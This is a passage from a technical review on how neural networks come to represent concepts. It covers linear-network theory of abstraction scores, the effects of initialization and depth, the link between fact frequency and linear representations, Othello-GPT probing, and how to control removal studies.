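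$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}.$$

For example, if $\nu_x = 0.5$ and $\nu_y = 0.08$, then $\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y} = 0.2$ and the final score is $0.8/1.2 \approx 0.67$, which is between the inputs' score of 0.33 and the targets' score of 0.85. If the targets are noiseless, as when one output gives the shape and another gives the colour, the final score is 1 however noisy the inputs are.

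The square root comes from the way each part grows during training. Let $\lambda$ be the strength of one part in the hidden layer (its squared length, suitably scaled), and let $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_y$ be its strengths in the inputs and targets. Then

$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt} \propto \lambda_x\lambda_y\,\frac{\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^2}.$$

While $\lambda$ is small, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to $\lambda_x\lambda_y$. Once $\lambda$ is large, the fraction is close to $1/\lambda$, so $\lambda$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\lambda_x\lambda_y\,t}$. The ratio of noise to signal therefore settles at $\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}$.

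### Starting weights and depth

The starting weights don't affect the final score in this model, but they can strongly affect the score a researcher measures before training converges. In the example above, the signal's initial growth rate is 25 times the noise's. Suppose both start at $\lambda = 0.001$, which gives a score of 0. By the time the signal reaches 1, the noise has only reached about 0.0015, and the score is 0.997. After 25 times as much training, the score is still 0.90, and it approaches 0.67 only much later.

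Yang and colleagues prove that smaller starting weights raise the peak score, and that the time spent near a perfect score grows without limit as the starting weights shrink. The proof assumes that $\nu_x\nu_y$ is below 1 and that the score starts below its final value. With very large starting weights, the score never rises noticeably above its final value. Two networks that differ only in the size of their starting weights could therefore score very differently after the same amount of training.

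Depth changes the final score itself. For a linear network with $L$ hidden layers, the final ratio in the last one is

$$\nu_\infty = \nu_x^{1/(L+1)}\,\nu_y^{L/(L+1)}.$$

More layers give the targets more influence. In the example, the score rises from 0.67 with one hidden layer to 0.79 with four and 0.82 with nine, and it approaches the targets' own score of 0.85 as more are added. If the targets were noisier than the inputs, extra layers would lower the score.

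The score also changes gradually from layer to layer within a network. In the network with four hidden layers, the first hidden layer ends at 0.49, while the single hidden layer of the shallow network reaches 0.67. Comparing "layer 1" in two networks of different depth can therefore produce a difference unrelated to their components.

These formulas make the simplifying assumptions that the readout is always the best one for the current hidden layer and that, in deeper networks, every layer contributes equally to the growth of each part. When Yang and colleagues simulated ordinary training of the two-layer network, its scores differed from those of the simplified version mainly at the start of training.

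They also trained small convolutional networks on images of red and blue cubes and spheres, using 20 random seeds for each setting. As predicted, larger starting weights lowered the highest score reached during training, and the final score rose with depth from two to eight blocks. These networks used ReLU, so the formulas' qualitative predictions hold beyond linear networks. They also had residual connections, so this experiment can't show what happens without a residual stream. In a separate convolutional network without residual connections, the score did not rise steadily and levelled off well below 1.

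### Why the theory doesn't cover intermediate variables

In the equation for $\lambda$, a variable with no component in the inputs has $\lambda_x = 0$, so the hidden layer never represents it. For instance, a linear network whose inputs encode Othello ownership and turn along separate directions can't develop a direction for disc colour, the product of the two. If a variable is missing from the targets, $\lambda_y = 0$ and its strength never grows beyond its starting value.

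Both limits apply to intermediate variables, so the theory does not explain why a network would represent one. It explains how training arranges concepts that are already in the data. Still, it shows that parallel directions can develop from little more than suitable data and a linear readout, so finding them in a transformer is not evidence that they depend on the transformer's other parts.

### Facts that occur often enough

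Most studies of the linear representation hypothesis offer examples or counterexamples. In their survey, Lee and colleagues list only one study as an empirical analysis of when the hypothesis holds. In that study, *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) connect linearity to how often facts occur in the training data.

They studied relations such as the one between a country and its capital, or between a musician and an instrument. For the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", let $h$ be the vector for "Miles Davis" at a middle layer and $o$ the final vector that produces "trumpet". The question is whether one matrix and one constant vector approximate the whole computation for every musician:

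$$o \approx Wh + b.$$

They estimated $W$ by averaging the derivative of $o$ with respect to $h$ over eight examples. They then used the map to edit $h$ to try to make the model name another musician's instrument, such as "guitar". The relation's causality score is the share of edits that work.

Across 24 relations, the causality score correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and object occurred together in the training data. The correlation was weaker for the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Average causality exceeded 0.9 for relations whose terms occurred together often enough:

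| Model | Parameters | Co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | about 4,000 |

The smaller model needed more examples, so size may matter too, although three models are too few to establish this. The stage of training mattered little. Relations that had passed the threshold after 41 billion of about 2 trillion training tokens already tended to have high scores. The link between linearity and term frequency also held between models. A regression fitted to OLMo-7B's linearity measurements predicted how often a term occurred in GPT-J's training data to within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a regression that used output probabilities and accuracy instead.

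The most interesting exception is the relation between a star and its constellation. OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time, but the causality score was only 44%. The terms in this relation occurred together about 21 times on average. So a network can recall two kinds of fact with the same components but compute only one of them in a nearly linear way.

The evidence is correlational, because Merullo and colleagues didn't retrain a model with some facts made rarer. Common relations may differ from rare ones in other ways, such as how many possible answers they have. The test is also more demanding than a linear probe, since it requires everything between a middle layer and the output to be roughly linear. A probe might still read the constellation from the star's vector when the relation fails this test. But the thresholds matter for anyone who trains an altered network on less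 data to save money. If the full data contain a pair 2,000 times, a quarter of the data would contain it about 500 times, which would take a relation from above OLMo-7B's threshold to below it.

### The same geometry in different architectures

The data can also lead different architectures to learn similar representations. Karkada and colleagues, who traced the circle of months to word co-occurrences, apply the same theory to years and places. In text, the frequency with which two years occur together falls roughly exponentially with the time between them. From this alone, the theory predicts that the vectors for successive years lie along an open, rippled curve. The researchers found that curve both in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside a large language model.

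For the 48 contiguous US states, the only assumption was that how often two states co-occur depends on the distance between them. From this, the theory predicts that the main directions of variation change slowly across the map. Word embeddings, text-embedding models and a large language model broadly matched this prediction.

They conclude that "task-agnostic and architecture-agnostic principles" largely govern this kind of geometry. But the layers of a language model do contribute something. When the context made clear that "May" meant the month, the representations of the months became increasingly circular as they passed through the layers. A word's place on the calendar or the map is a property of the input, like the shapes and colours in the linear network, and not the result of a calculation.

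### Othello with one layer and one head

Othello can be used to test the effect of network size when the network has to compute a variable. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained versions of Othello-GPT with one to eight layers and either one or eight attention heads per layer. The smallest, with one layer and one head, still predicted a legal move about 95% of the time, and the largest models did so more than 99% of the time.

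A linear probe could read "mine", "yours" and "empty" from the one-layer networks about as well as from the first layer of the deeper ones (90.8% in the network with eight layers and eight heads). A partly accurate linear representation of the board therefore doesn't require a deep network. It is less certain how much of the board the one-layer network computes, because a probe can classify many squares correctly using only which squares are empty and who first played on the others, without any information about flips. Hazineh and colleagues found attention heads that follow each player's own moves even in a one-layer network, and these could supply that information. Comparing the probe with a baseline that ignores flips would show whether the network computes more than this.

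Hazineh and colleagues also tested whether the networks use their encoding of the board to choose moves. They took two possible next moves from the same position, edited the activations after one move to match the board after the other, and checked whether the output scores changed accordingly. The scores did change when they edited the middle layers of the largest network, mainly early in the game, and the results were similar in a network with four layers and one head. The edits didn't have this effect in the one-layer networks. They conclude that shallow networks encode the board linearly but don't use that encoding to choose moves.

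A simpler explanation for the failure is that, in a one-layer network, only the final normalization and the unembedding come after the edit. Whether a move is legal depends on combinations of discs, which a linear readout can't compute from an edited board. The network could have used ownership inside its only block, before the edit. The edits also failed in the last two layers of the eight-layer network, even though the probes there were almost perfect. Depth therefore affects whether a steering experiment can succeed, and a removal study that leaves too few layers after the edit could wrongly suggest that the variable plays no role.

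### Two predictions that failed

In 2026, a researcher tested a simple rule for predicting which variables a task will lead a network to encode. The rule is that a transformer encodes a feature in its residual stream if and only if it needs that feature to predict the next token. The researcher recorded two sets of predictions in a public code repository before obtaining the data for them, so nobody could adjust the predictions to fit the results.

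The first task was finding a path through an 8×8 maze. The next step depends only on the current cell and the goal, so under the rule, a network should not encode the starting cell late in the path. The researcher predicted that a probe for the starting cell would do at most 10 percentage points better on the trained network than on an untrained one. The prediction failed, as the probe scored 20% on the trained network and 5% on the untrained one.

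The researcher then weakened the rule to allow that attention might copy features of particular input positions forward even when the network doesn't need them. Features that the network would have to compute, and doesn't need, should still be absent. The second task, predicting entries in a web server's logs, tested both parts of this rule. As predicted, a probe could read the size of the first request in a session, with a gain of 17 points over an untrained network. But it could also read a running count of large responses, which should have been absent. The gain there was 29 points, or 22 after allowing for the position in the session, against a predicted maximum of 10.

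These transformers are small. The probes had a hidden layer, so the results concern whether the information is present, not whether it is encoded linearly. Of the three variables, only the running count is a true intermediate variable. It may have been useful but not strictly necessary, since a session with many large responses may be more likely to produce another. Even so, the failures show that it is hard to deduce what a network will encode from the rules of its task. A removal study should therefore first confirm that the intact network encodes the variable.

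### What a removal study has to hold fixed

The data and the targets are the easiest factors to control. Researchers should train both networks on the same examples, in the same order and the same number of times, and compare the same variable in both. Changing only the targets can determine whether a network encodes a variable at all. In the bracket experiments, networks trained to output nesting depth did not encode the bracket type.

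Size is harder to control. In a transformer without MLPs, adding attention layers restores the depth and widening the network restores the parameter count. But width can change the code by itself, as it did in the recurrent networks that switched from an onion code to separate subspaces. Researchers can train several intact networks that cover the same range of widths and depths as the altered ones, then compare layers by relative depth as well as by number.

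The starting weights and the optimizer could also affect the representation, and the language model without skip connections needed special versions of both. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) compares three optimizers and reports systematic differences in the quality of the learned features, even with the same architecture and training budget. The intact network should therefore use the same special versions, even if it would train well without them.

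When two networks are trained for the same number of steps, one may have learned the task and the other not, but training them to the same accuracy gives one more exposure to the data. Running the probes throughout training allows both comparisons. It also shows whether a high abstraction score is temporary, like the linear network's 0.997, which eventually falls to 0.67.

If two intact networks with different random seeds or initialization scales differ from each other as much as an intact network differs from an altered one, the experiment gives no reason to attribute the difference to the component.
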